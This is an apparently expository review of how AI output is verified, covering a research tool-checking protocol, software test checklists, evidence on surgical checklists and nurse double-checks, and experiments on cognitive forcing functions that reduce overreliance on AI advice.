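- The reason for trusting the tool is known, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic or approximation within stated limits.

Eigner and colleagues want the tools, taken together, to be trusted for at least two different reasons. The AI writes the code for each tool directly from the frozen claim, because translating one tool's code for another would copy any misreading of the claim. It then states in a plain sentence what each piece of code tests, for example that it checks a formula for only two particular numbers.

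At the second decision point, the researcher reviews how the AI read each ambiguous claim. An audit then compares the claims with what the tools ran. The auditor, which may be an AI, does not see the code author's reasoning and works out for itself which code checks which claim. It looks for known traps, such as a gap in a proof or missing data in a statistical test. It also changes one detail at a time to see whether the check fails. For example, if a program is meant to check that 6 always divides n³ − n, replacing 6 with 7 should make the check fail, because n³ − n is 6 when n = 2. If the check still passes, the program was not testing that detail.

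The auditor gives each claim one of five results: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. At the third decision point, the researcher deals with each mismatch by ordering a new attempt, accepting it with a label, approving a revised claim or stopping. At the fourth, the researcher accepts or rejects the results and settles borderline entries in a report of the dialogue. That report quotes the human's messages, counts the corrections in each direction that changed the next step, and marks the turning points. It gives no overall percentage for the AI's share, because a change of concept and a thousand lines of code can't be measured in the same unit.

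### A claim with two readings

On 21 October 2026, Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage on two claims: that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. Claude, an AI agent, wrote code for the Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. Before any tool ran, it split the second claim in two because 0.37 could be exact or rounded.

| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
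|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| The largest value is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The largest value rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

The proof is short. For any number t, 1 + t ≤ eᵗ. Setting t = x − 1 gives x ≤ eˣ⁻¹, and multiplying both sides by e⁻ˣ gives

**xe⁻ˣ ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.3679.**

The two sides are equal at x = 1, so the largest value is exactly 1/e, which rounds to 0.37. MATLAB found the value at x = 1 but could not prove that no other value is larger.

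The plain-sentence step also showed that MATLAB had checked only part of the proof of the first claim. MATLAB tested the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6, but the reason these cover every n appeared only in a code comment.

Each tool took less than 40 seconds, and only the claim's author could say which reading of 0.37 was intended. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit or write the dialogue report for this example, and they did not measure the catch rate or the human time. The AI had also proposed the two claims, each with a typical ambiguity, so the run does not show whether it would notice an ambiguity in someone else's paper. The same AI wrote all the code, so it could misread a claim the same way three times.

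### Software: turning examples into tests

Microsoft's *Verification-driven tooling prompts for fast-moving codebases* (2026) begins with an engineer helping a team build a script to find dead code, meaning code that nothing uses. An AI agent did the research. The script relied on four existing tools: ruff, vulture, biome and knip. It missed unused private members, which are functions or variables that only the class containing them may use, because the working definition of dead code had left them out. The team never fixed the script. The engineer thinks they should have begun with the checklist.

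The software protocol starts from real examples in the team's own code. Suppose the team finds a private function for an old discount that is dead because nothing calls it. They also find a PDF exporter that no other file mentions, but which is still live because the program loads it by name from a settings file. The AI agent turns such examples into detection classes (what the tool must find) and exclusions (what the tool must leave alone), then writes a test for each.

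| Real example | General category | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old discount function | Detection class: unused private members | Add an unused private function and run the check | Tool flags it |
| PDF exporter | Exclusion: code loaded by name | Add a component loaded from settings and run the full script | Tool does not flag it |

Tests of the detection classes show whether the tool can catch errors, and tests of the exclusions show whether it raises false alarms. The engineer warns that an AI agent will probably skip the exclusions. Each test should also include the exact command to run, though the post's sample tables contain only descriptions such as "Run dependency analysis".

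With this checklist, the team would probably have discovered the problem before relying on the script, since its tools would have failed the test for unused private members. But passing a test shows only that the tool found that example. If two unused private functions call each other, a tool that looks for calls may treat both as in use. The categories also depend on which examples someone collects, and a team that had never noticed an unused private function might have left that category out again. The post's starter list includes it, but the engineer wrote the list after the failure.

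### Who sets the criteria, and what remains

| Design | Who sets the criteria | When | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | The protocol's designers wrote the questions, and the firm sets criteria for each unit of work | Before the model's advice | A signed record of the estimate, advice, answers and disputes |
| Research | The researcher states the claims and conditions, and default rules settle small ambiguities | Before any tool runs | Claims, readings, code, raw output, mismatches and the dialogue report |
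| Software | The AI agent drafts them from the team's examples | Before the team chooses its tools | Tests with expected results |

Criteria set early can still miss the right claim. Covering it takes someone who knows that 0.37 was a rounded figure or that the program loads the exporter from a settings file. The risk seems greatest in the software protocol, where an AI drafts the criteria and the team may not read them closely.

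The records also differ in how much a later reader can check. A software team can run its tests again after every update, and a researcher can rerun the code on the frozen claims. A reviewer of the accounting record can open the sources but has to take the auditor's answers largely on trust.

The easiest part to reuse is probably the plain sentence stating what a check tested. For the check that used the wrong Barclays page, it would be "the total adjustment on page 324 is £36 million", which is clearly not about the Stage 1 allowance. Eigner and colleagues treat such sentences only as a signal, because an AI that misread the claim may also misdescribe the check. Someone who knows what the figure is for should write the sentence, or at least read it with the page open.

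## Surgical checklists and double-checked medicines

There is much more evidence on hospital checks than on the accounting, research and software protocols. Surgical teams around the world use a written checklist, nurses have double-checked medicines for decades, and researchers have measured deaths, complications and drug errors with and without these checks. Studies of AI checking rarely measure real harm.

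The surgical checklist probably helps, though by less than the first large study suggested. There is little evidence that double-checking medicines, as nurses usually do it, reduces errors.

### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) turned them into a 19-item list that the surgical team goes through aloud at three points.

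| Pause | When | Who speaks | Some of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | At least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional | The patient has confirmed their identity, the procedure and the site. Everyone knows about any allergy. The device that measures blood oxygen works. |
| Time out | Before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone has given their name and role. The patient has had antibiotics within the past hour or does not need them. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss. |
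| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | A nurse reads out the items, then the surgeon, nurse and anaesthesia professional discuss recovery | The needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete. The specimen label has the patient's name on it. |

Most items check whether the team has done something it already knows it should do. A few, such as the introductions and the surgeon's forecast, are meant to make people talk to each other.

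### Three studies, three results

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. Between October 2007 and September 2008, they followed one group of patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and another group afterwards. Each hospital also learned where its practice fell short, trained its staff and received a visit from the research team.

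Ontario's health ministry later required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared health records from the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist.

The third study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015), is a randomised trial from Norway.

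| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Before and after | Stepped-wedge trial |
| Patients or procedures without the list | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Patients or procedures after its introduction | 3,955 | 106,370 | 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

Complications and deaths both fell by more than chance would easily produce in the eight hospitals. In Norway only complications did, and in Ontario neither did. The Norwegian death figures also leave out operations where the team did not complete the checklist. The three studies defined and recorded complications differently, so their starting levels are not directly comparable.

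In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the new practice, and the groups then adopt it one at a time, in random order, until all have it. In Norway, the groups were five surgical specialties in two hospitals. After three months of ordinary care, orthopaedics began using the checklist, and another specialty joined every three or four weeks. If a milder winter or a new drug had made surgery safer everywhere, the specialties still waiting for the checklist should have improved too. A simple before-and-after study lacks this comparison. The design also suits a practice that doctors would think it wrong to withhold, since every group eventually gets it.

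The Norwegian trial is still small in an important respect, because it randomised only five groups. By chance, all three specialties at the larger hospital started using the checklist before the two at the smaller one, so late in the trial the only patients treated without it were at the smaller hospital. Haugen and colleagues also did not calculate how similar the patients within a specialty were, so their results probably look more precise than they are.

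### Why the results differ

Ontario's teams may not have really used the checklist. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but those figures were self-reported, and nobody recorded how the teams went through it. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial to accompany the study, and The Hospitalist ran his remarks under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result, and cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations.

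In the figures they quote from that hospital, the odds of death fell sharply for patients whose teams completed the list, but for patients whose teams skipped it, the odds were 57% higher than before the hospital had a list. Teams probably skip the list when the patient is very ill and there is no time, since it is hard to see how skipping a list could be worse than never having had one. Comparing completed with skipped lists therefore makes any checklist look better than it is. A firm that compared AI-assisted reports with and without a completed form would have the same problem.

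The Norwegian nurses recorded checklist use during each operation, and teams completed all three parts 73% of the time. Complications fell to 11.5% in those operations. Based on the published rates, the complication rate works out to about 15% in the other 820, where teams used part of the list or none of it. That is still well below the 19.9% before the checklist was introduced, so either partial use also helps or something besides the list was improving.

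Ontario's patients also had less to gain because many were very unlikely to die. About 61% of the procedures there were day surgery, and a fifth were on eyes. However, when Urbach and colleagues looked at inpatients alone, the risk of death fell only from 1.71% before the checklist to 1.58% after, a change that could easily be due to chance. The inpatients' starting risk was similar to the 1.5% in the eight hospitals, so low starting risk is at best part of the explanation.

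In the eight-hospital study, complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the hospitals in high-income countries and from 11.7% to 6.8% in the others. The Norwegian trial also found a benefit in a wealthy health system. These results conflict with *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, the review found that the checklist works in poor countries but not in rich ones.

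The checklist's benefit may depend more on how often teams had been skipping the steps than on national income. At one of the lower-income hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% before the checklist to 96% afterwards, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That hospital treated 9% of the patients in the study but accounted for more than a third of the overall fall in complications. The overall result remained significant when Haynes and colleagues left out any one hospital.

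Study design is another possible reason. Staff in the eight hospitals knew they were in a study, and people often work more carefully when watched. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the fall in complications, but knowing about the study could still have affected how staff worked. The Ontario study covered nearly every hospital in the province, so its sample was not skewed toward enthusiastic ones. But it was also a before-and-after comparison, and it relied on health records, which are a poor way to count complications.

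The two studies' findings on deaths differ less than their headlines suggest. In Ontario, the odds of death fell by an estimated 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That interval rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, but it is consistent with a modest benefit.

The benefit may come from teamwork rather than from the checklist items. One high-income hospital in the first study carried out six key safety steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, yet its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The steps that the researchers tracked can't explain this fall. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, so the introductions and briefings might explain it, but the effect of being part of a study might too. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies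 that found large effects either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. However, Haugen and colleagues found no improvement in safety culture when they measured it alongside their trial, although complications fell.

### What the later reviews add

*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, 2018) combined 11 studies. It included the Ontario study and the study of eight hospitals, but not the Norwegian trial, whose checklist had been modified. Patients whose teams used the checklist had 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so these averages are a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

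In one of the 11, the group's own study of 44,814 patients in 27 countries, patients treated with the checklist had about half the odds of dying but just as many complications. A list that prevents mistakes should reduce complications too. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals that routinely use the list may give better care in general. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed this analysis and two others with a standard quality tool. All three favoured the checklist, but all received the lowest confidence rating, "critically low".

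The most useful review for anyone designing a check is probably *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), which covers 300 studies. Only 38% of them described how teams completed the list, so for most of the research it is impossible to tell whether teams stopped and talked or just ticked the boxes. Among the studies that did describe this, the benefit was clearer for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications and deaths.

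We think the surgical checklist probably reduces complications where staff used to skip important steps and have had some training in using it. Simply mandating it seems to achieve much less.

### When a second nurse checks the dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The value of the second check depends on what the first nurse tells the second.

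Suppose a child needs 180 mg of a liquid drug that contains 50 mg per millilitre. The right volume is 3.6 ml, but the first nurse misreads the strength as 100 mg per millilitre and draws up 1.8 ml. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and the label, calculates 3.6 ml alone, and only then compares it with the first nurse's 1.8 ml. In a primed check, the first nurse says, "180 mg at 100 per ml, so 1.8. Agreed?" The second nurse divides 180 by 100, gets 1.8 and agrees. Both nurses divided correctly but used the wrong strength, so the child gets half the dose.

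In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
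|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An audit that recorded only whether two nurses had checked would have found excellent compliance. But the odds of an error were only 11% lower with a double-check (95% confidence interval 35% lower to 21% higher). The study included too few unchecked doses to rule out a moderate benefit. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

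For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. When they did, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the errors were potentially less serious. Perhaps people pay more attention to a check they chose to make. But careful nurses may also ask for more checks, or nurses may ask for them with certain drugs, so we would not conclude that making a check voluntary improves it.

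Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison with 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines after a single check and 2.12 after a double-check. At these rates, a hospital would spend about 124 hours on double-checking to prevent one error. The figures come from different settings, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower, but a hospital would clearly benefit from knowing which errors could kill someone before deciding what to double-check.

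Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 said whether and how they had separated independent from primed checks. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025), cites it as showing that double-checking is not effective, which is a stronger claim than it made.

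*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff had made before the double-check and that still reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't notice the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. On real wards, the obstacles include interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026).

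### What carries over to AI output

A person who reads an AI summary and then opens the lease is much like the second nurse who has just heard "1.8". They know what they are supposed to find and may stop at the first clause that agrees with it. For an independent check, the manager would give a colleague the lease, without the summary, and ask how much notice the firm must give. The auditor's independent estimate in the accounting protocol serves the same purpose. Both checks repeat part of the work, so they make most sense for the few facts on which a decision depends. A second AI model used as a check also needs to work without seeing the first answer.

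The timing of the surgical pauses should carry over well to AI-written reports. Each pause comes just before a step that is hard to undo, while the people who can fix a problem are still in the room. The equivalent for a report is to check it against the open sources before it goes to the client. Most items on the surgical checklist are also things that someone can see or count. "Read the heading above the figure on page 324" is closer to such an item than "confirm that the figure is accurate", and following it would have exposed the mix-up in the Barclays report.

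A list of this kind should help most with steps that people know about but skip. Opening the cited source is an obvious example, since few people click on references. Ontario's 98% and the children's hospital's near-perfect compliance are warnings against treating completed forms as proof that people checked. A law firm's rule that someone must verify every citation could have the same problem.

Other features don't carry over well. An operating team has several people who know different things about the same patient, and if the checklist works by getting them to talk, someone alone with a chatbot will get little of that benefit. Surgical checklists also mostly prevent omissions, such as a missed antibiotic, whereas checking AI output means finding an error that is already there and may look convincing. The fall in surgical complications therefore can't be used to estimate what share of AI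 errors a checklist would catch.

The surgical checklist also drew on decades of experience of what goes wrong in operations, and covers most of it in 19 items. AI errors are harder to list in advance. The lease summary might state the notice period, end date and penalty correctly, but say that the tenant may end the lease early when only the landlord can. A checklist that covers only those three facts would miss this error. Adding an item about who can end the lease early would catch it next time, but the next summary may be wrong in some other way.

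The surgeon's account of critical and unexpected steps, one item on the surgical checklist, might help with this because it has no fixed answer. An AI checklist could include a similar question, such as "What else in this document would change the decision?" The person answering would need to read the lease itself, since a summary doesn't show what it leaves out.

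## Questions people must answer before accepting AI output

Someone in a hurry can skip a checklist item such as "What else in this document would change the decision?" A cognitive forcing function prevents this by making them think, answer or wait before they can accept the AI's output. For example, the software might disable the "accept" button until they type an answer, or hide the AI's advice until they write down their own view.

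In an influential early experiment, designs like these stopped some people from following wrong advice but did not raise the overall number of right answers. Three later experiments used writing tasks, and none clearly showed that a compulsory question or step helps people catch more errors.

### Why make people stop

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often reach a wrong diagnosis because they put information together badly, not because they lack knowledge. Hospitals can train doctors to recognise such mistakes, and can also interrupt them at the moment of decision with a checklist, a pause, or a requirement to exclude an alternative first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such interruptions on people using AI advice.

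Buçinca and colleagues think that most people form a general view of how competent an AI is and follow or ignore it accordingly, because reading every explanation takes effort. Many designers had hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes by letting them spot bad reasons, but even a clear explanation won't help someone who doesn't read it. Explanations can also make people less likely to catch mistakes, because the mere presence of reasons looks like a sign of competence.

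They tested three forcing designs:

- The person answers alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change the answer. People who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it.
- The person waits 30 seconds for the suggestion, which leaves time to form a guess.
- The person sees the suggestion only after clicking a button. People sometimes resist advice they did not ask for, and someone who has asked for it may read it more carefully.

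### When the AI misses the rice

The experiment included 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace. They looked at photographs of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options.

A simulated AI gave suggestions but failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the questions. Given a plate of salmon, rice and carrots, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots. Besides the three forcing designs, two designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. In a sixth version, people worked without AI.

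| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The second row shows how much a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy. People got about half the answers right without AI, but only 8% when they saw the wrong suggestion with an explanation. The forcing designs recovered just under half of that loss, so people still did much worse with them than without AI.

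Over all questions, the forcing and explanation designs gave almost the same results. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. So the forcing designs may have led some people to reject good advice. The estimate is rough, and the five-point gap could be chance. If it is real, the forcing designs would match explanations overall when the AI is wrong about a fifth of the time, and do worse with a more reliable AI. They could still be worth using where following wrong advice does much more damage than ignoring good advice.

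### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Other researchers often repeat this, but the evidence for it is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the explanation designs, a statistically significant difference (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The differences in trust and preference were not statistically significant, and people found the task about equally difficult with either type of design.

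The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted or liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. A demanding design could make people both annoyed and careful, or suspicious people could rate the AI poorly and ignore its advice whatever the design.

The researchers also compared how much the designs helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking and those who enjoy it less. Among those who enjoy it, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But when answers were judged only on finding the right ingredient, the two groups gained similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Whether forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking therefore depends on the measure.

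All of this concerns short suggestions with one best answer. A person reviewing a report must judge several pages of text, where the error may be an omission or a wrong emphasis.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan, a list of the steps they propose to follow, before or alongside the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice errors in it. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

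| Task | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Library notice (a warm-up) | None |
| Report on reviews of a productivity app | A step that favours the positive reviews |
| Persuasive essay on importing medicines | None |
| Summary of council minutes for the mayor | No step for follow-up actions |
| Summary of a news article on new research about Anne Frank's death | Two irrelevant steps |

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were to use. One group then answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered what-if questions, a third answered both kinds, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". All participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback on what needed to change. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it found no error where there was none.

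The app review example shows how the questions worked. Many users had complained that their notes did not sync and that reminders vanished. Step 5 of the plan was "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements", and the draft followed this step by describing a "largely positive user experience".

An assumption question asked what assumptions lay behind a step. For step 5, people could tick "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important", tick an option saying that a balanced account of good and bad points would be more persuasive, or write their own assumption. They had to do this for at least one of the six steps, of their choice. These questions came after the plan and the draft, unlike the assumption record proposed in Deggendorf, which the user writes before consulting the AI.

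The what-if questions were the same in every task. People first picked the most critical step in the plan, then answered "What happens if this step fails or changes?" in a few words. They could reply "No impact".

### What the questions changed

People who answered assumption questions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered what-if questions (p = 0.008), and their feedback was more accurate (p = 0.04). A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Both p-values are corrected for comparing several pairs of groups. The published effect sizes imply that the groups differed by at most about 20 percentage points in how often they accepted flawed work and 12 in accuracy.

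No group differed significantly from the control group in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, so the tests do not establish that assumption questions reduce overreliance compared with no questions, although Ghosh and colleagues write that they "most effectively reduced overreliance". The what-if group had a higher rate of overreliance than any other group, including the control group. Part of the gap between the two kinds of question may therefore come from what-if questions distracting people, rather than assumption questions helping them.

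After the questions, members of the assumption group revised their rating of the work significantly more often than the control group did. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individuals and tasks, and a revised rating can be worse than the original.

These tests also treat each person's five judgements as independent. If some people miss most errors and others catch most of them, five answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from five people, and the p-values are too small. An analysis of accuracy in the appendix accounts for this, as well as for the task, the person's thinking style and their experience with AI, and its results point in the opposite direction.

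### A reversed result in the appendix

In the adjusted analysis, the odds of accurate feedback with assumption questions were 0.45 times the odds with no questions. Taken literally, the questions that looked best in the main results more than halved people's odds of getting it right. The four groups also appear in exactly the opposite order:

| Group | Accuracy in the main results | Adjusted accuracy in the appendix | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is reversed |
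|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | Highest | 33% | 67% |
| Both kinds | Second | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | Third | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | Lowest | 58% | 42% |

Adjusting for differences between people can change a ranking, but it is very unlikely to reverse it completely. Most likely, the analysis coded inaccurate feedback as 1 and accurate feedback as 0, instead of the reverse. The paper does not mention such a mistake, but other details fit this explanation. In the main results, people were less accurate on the three tasks with planted errors, while in the appendix they appear more accurate on them. The appendix also describes its results as "consistent with" the main ones, and presents the low figure for assumption questions as a sign that people made fewer mistakes.

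If the coding is reversed, the odds ratio becomes 1/0.45, or about 2.2, in favour of assumption questions, which would be a substantial benefit over no questions.

But the appendix gives two very different p-values for this comparison. The odds ratio has p = 0.002, while a second test, which corrects for comparing all four groups with each other, gives p = 0.33. That correction should raise 0.002 only to about 0.01. The second test also gives a lower p-value, 0.06, for the 9-point gap between the assumption group and the group with both kinds than for the 19-point gap between the assumption group and the control group, even though the control group was about as large as the group with both kinds. At least one of these numbers or labels is probably wrong.

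The adjusted analysis doesn't establish whether assumption questions are better than no questions. The main results give some reason to prefer them to what-if questions for reviewing plans like these.

### Questions that give away the answer

Hints in the multiple-choice options complicate even the comparison between the two kinds of question. In the app-review task, the option about a balanced account comes close to telling people what is wrong with step 5. In the council task, where the error was that the plan left out follow-up actions, one of the options for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness". The what-if questions contained no such hints. The experiment therefore compared specific multiple-choice questions with general open ones, as well as two kinds of thinking.

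A working tool could also have an AI write specific questions about each plan. But a model that has misunderstood the task may write questions based on the same misunderstanding. Questions can also contain plain mistakes. Step 2 of the news summary plan is one of the two irrelevant steps, but in the published materials, the question about it repeats the wording of step 1. If participants saw that version, it pointed them away from the error.

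The AI had also made some errors that nobody planted. In the draft summary of the council meeting, the vote is described as unanimous, but the minutes record only that the motion carried. Someone who reported this but didn't mention follow-up actions would have scored as inaccurate under the researchers' rule, even though they had found a real error, and a more serious one for a mayor's briefing.

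The control group was also more alert than an ordinary user, because all participants had to write feedback and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. Someone who would otherwise have sent the draft without checking it might gain more from a compulsory question. But participants who got the questions saw them only five times, so they had little chance to get used to them.

Uneven dropout may also have skewed the results. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started at about the same size. But 60 people finished in the control group, 59 in the group with both kinds of question, 50 in the what-if group and 45 in the assumption group. If the least patient people had left the assumption group, the rest would have looked more careful than average. The questions don't obviously explain the losses, since the people who had to answer both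 kinds mostly stayed.

### What people found helpful

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people found the what-if questions more helpful but performed worse with them. People did rate the what-if questions higher, but the difference between the two kinds of question was not significant. The group that answered both kinds gave significantly higher ratings than either group that answered only one, but it did not do significantly better than any other group on accuracy or overreliance. This is some evidence that people's ratings are a poor guide to which questions work.

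The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried both kinds of question and the version without questions. Six preferred the assumption questions, four preferred the what-if questions and one preferred no questions. One participant called the what-if questions "more mental work than I expected".

The interviews suggest how either kind of question might help. Seven of the 12 participants looked at the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. When the questions appeared, people often went back to the source, including some who had hardly looked at it before. One participant had skimmed the draft of the app report and did not know where to begin checking. The assumption question directed them to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the source. If this is how the questions work, an instruction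 to open the source might help as much.

### Writing one's own answer first

Making people answer before they see the AI's version seems like the strictest way to keep them independent, and the accounting protocol relies on it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. They asked 34 employees of a large company to write answers to questions about benefits, leave and travel, using the company's documents. The finished answers were meant to be good enough to train a customer-support model.

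Each person answered eight questions with suggestions from Flan-T5-XXL, a much weaker model than those in use today. Four suggestions were right and four were plausible but wrong. The researchers gave each participant one of three forcing designs, which appeared in half of the tasks:

- Write an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then submit either one or a mixture.
- Read the company document before seeing the rest of the task.
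- See the AI's suggestion together with the document, in which coloured highlights mark the passages most similar to it.

Answers averaged 5.77 for quality when the suggestion was right and 4.34 when it was wrong. None of the three designs significantly reduced this drop. Quality may have been slightly better overall in tasks with a forcing design, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.079).

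The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit because it collected only 272 answers, about 23 for each combination of design, right or wrong suggestion, and forcing step on or off. People also used only 13% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 92% of the right ones, so there was little overreliance to prevent.

The drop in quality may partly reflect harder questions, since the same four questions always came with a wrong suggestion. One was about how many days of maternity leave an employee would get. The answer was not in the document, so the right response was to admit this and send the employee to their manager.

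One participant's case shows more clearly how writing first can fail. They initially wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the AI's wrong suggestion, they told the employee to sign up for benefits with a new employer or risk losing some of the existing ones. Huang and colleagues had worried that an auditor might stick to a wrong first estimate, but this participant replaced a harmless answer with a false one.

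Other people kept the AI's error alongside the correction. In one task, the AI wrongly said that an employee could use the corporate credit card for a private hotel stay. One participant copied this sentence and then added the correct rule, that private bookings go on a personal card. This answer doesn't fit into a count of accepted and rejected suggestions, so someone has to read the final text to measure a catch rate for written work.

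Ashktorab and colleagues also warn that forcing can backfire. On tasks without a forcing step, people who had to write first on other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw highlights on other tasks. The researchers suggest that people who found the extra work tiring relied on the AI once they no longer had to do it. One participant complained that it is "always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch".

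This is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.09). The tasks also came in random order, so people probably did some of the tasks without the requirement before they had ever had to write first, and fatigue could not explain heavier use of the AI in those tasks.

### Earning access to the AI's text

Another approach lets people use an AI from the start but stops it from writing for them until they have done some thinking. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called Engage-to-Unlock. In the experiment, 398 people each wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout.

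In the Engage-to-Unlock group, the chatbot at first only guided and questioned people, like a tutor. A second AI model monitored the draft, and once the draft contained a position and at least one supporting claim, the writer could switch to a mode that produced text directly. Each writer in a fourth group got this mode after the same delay as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, whether or not they had written anything.

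Everyone then checked eight short AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Four were sound, and the other four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that did not follow from it. This task tests whether early effort makes people better at checking AI output later.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 23.3 min | 28.0 min | 27.6 min |
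| Time spent checking eight passages | 22.2 min | 17.4 min | 20.3 min |
| Flawed passages detected | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Right type of flaw, among those detected | 78% | 90% | 84% |
| Flawed passages both detected and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |

Doing some of the thinking first did not raise the catch rate, which was about one half in all three groups. People missed the other half even though they had the sources open and had just written an essay based on them. Judging by the overall accuracy figures, they accepted between 74% and 84% of the sound passages across the whole experiment, a false-alarm rate of between 16% and 26%.

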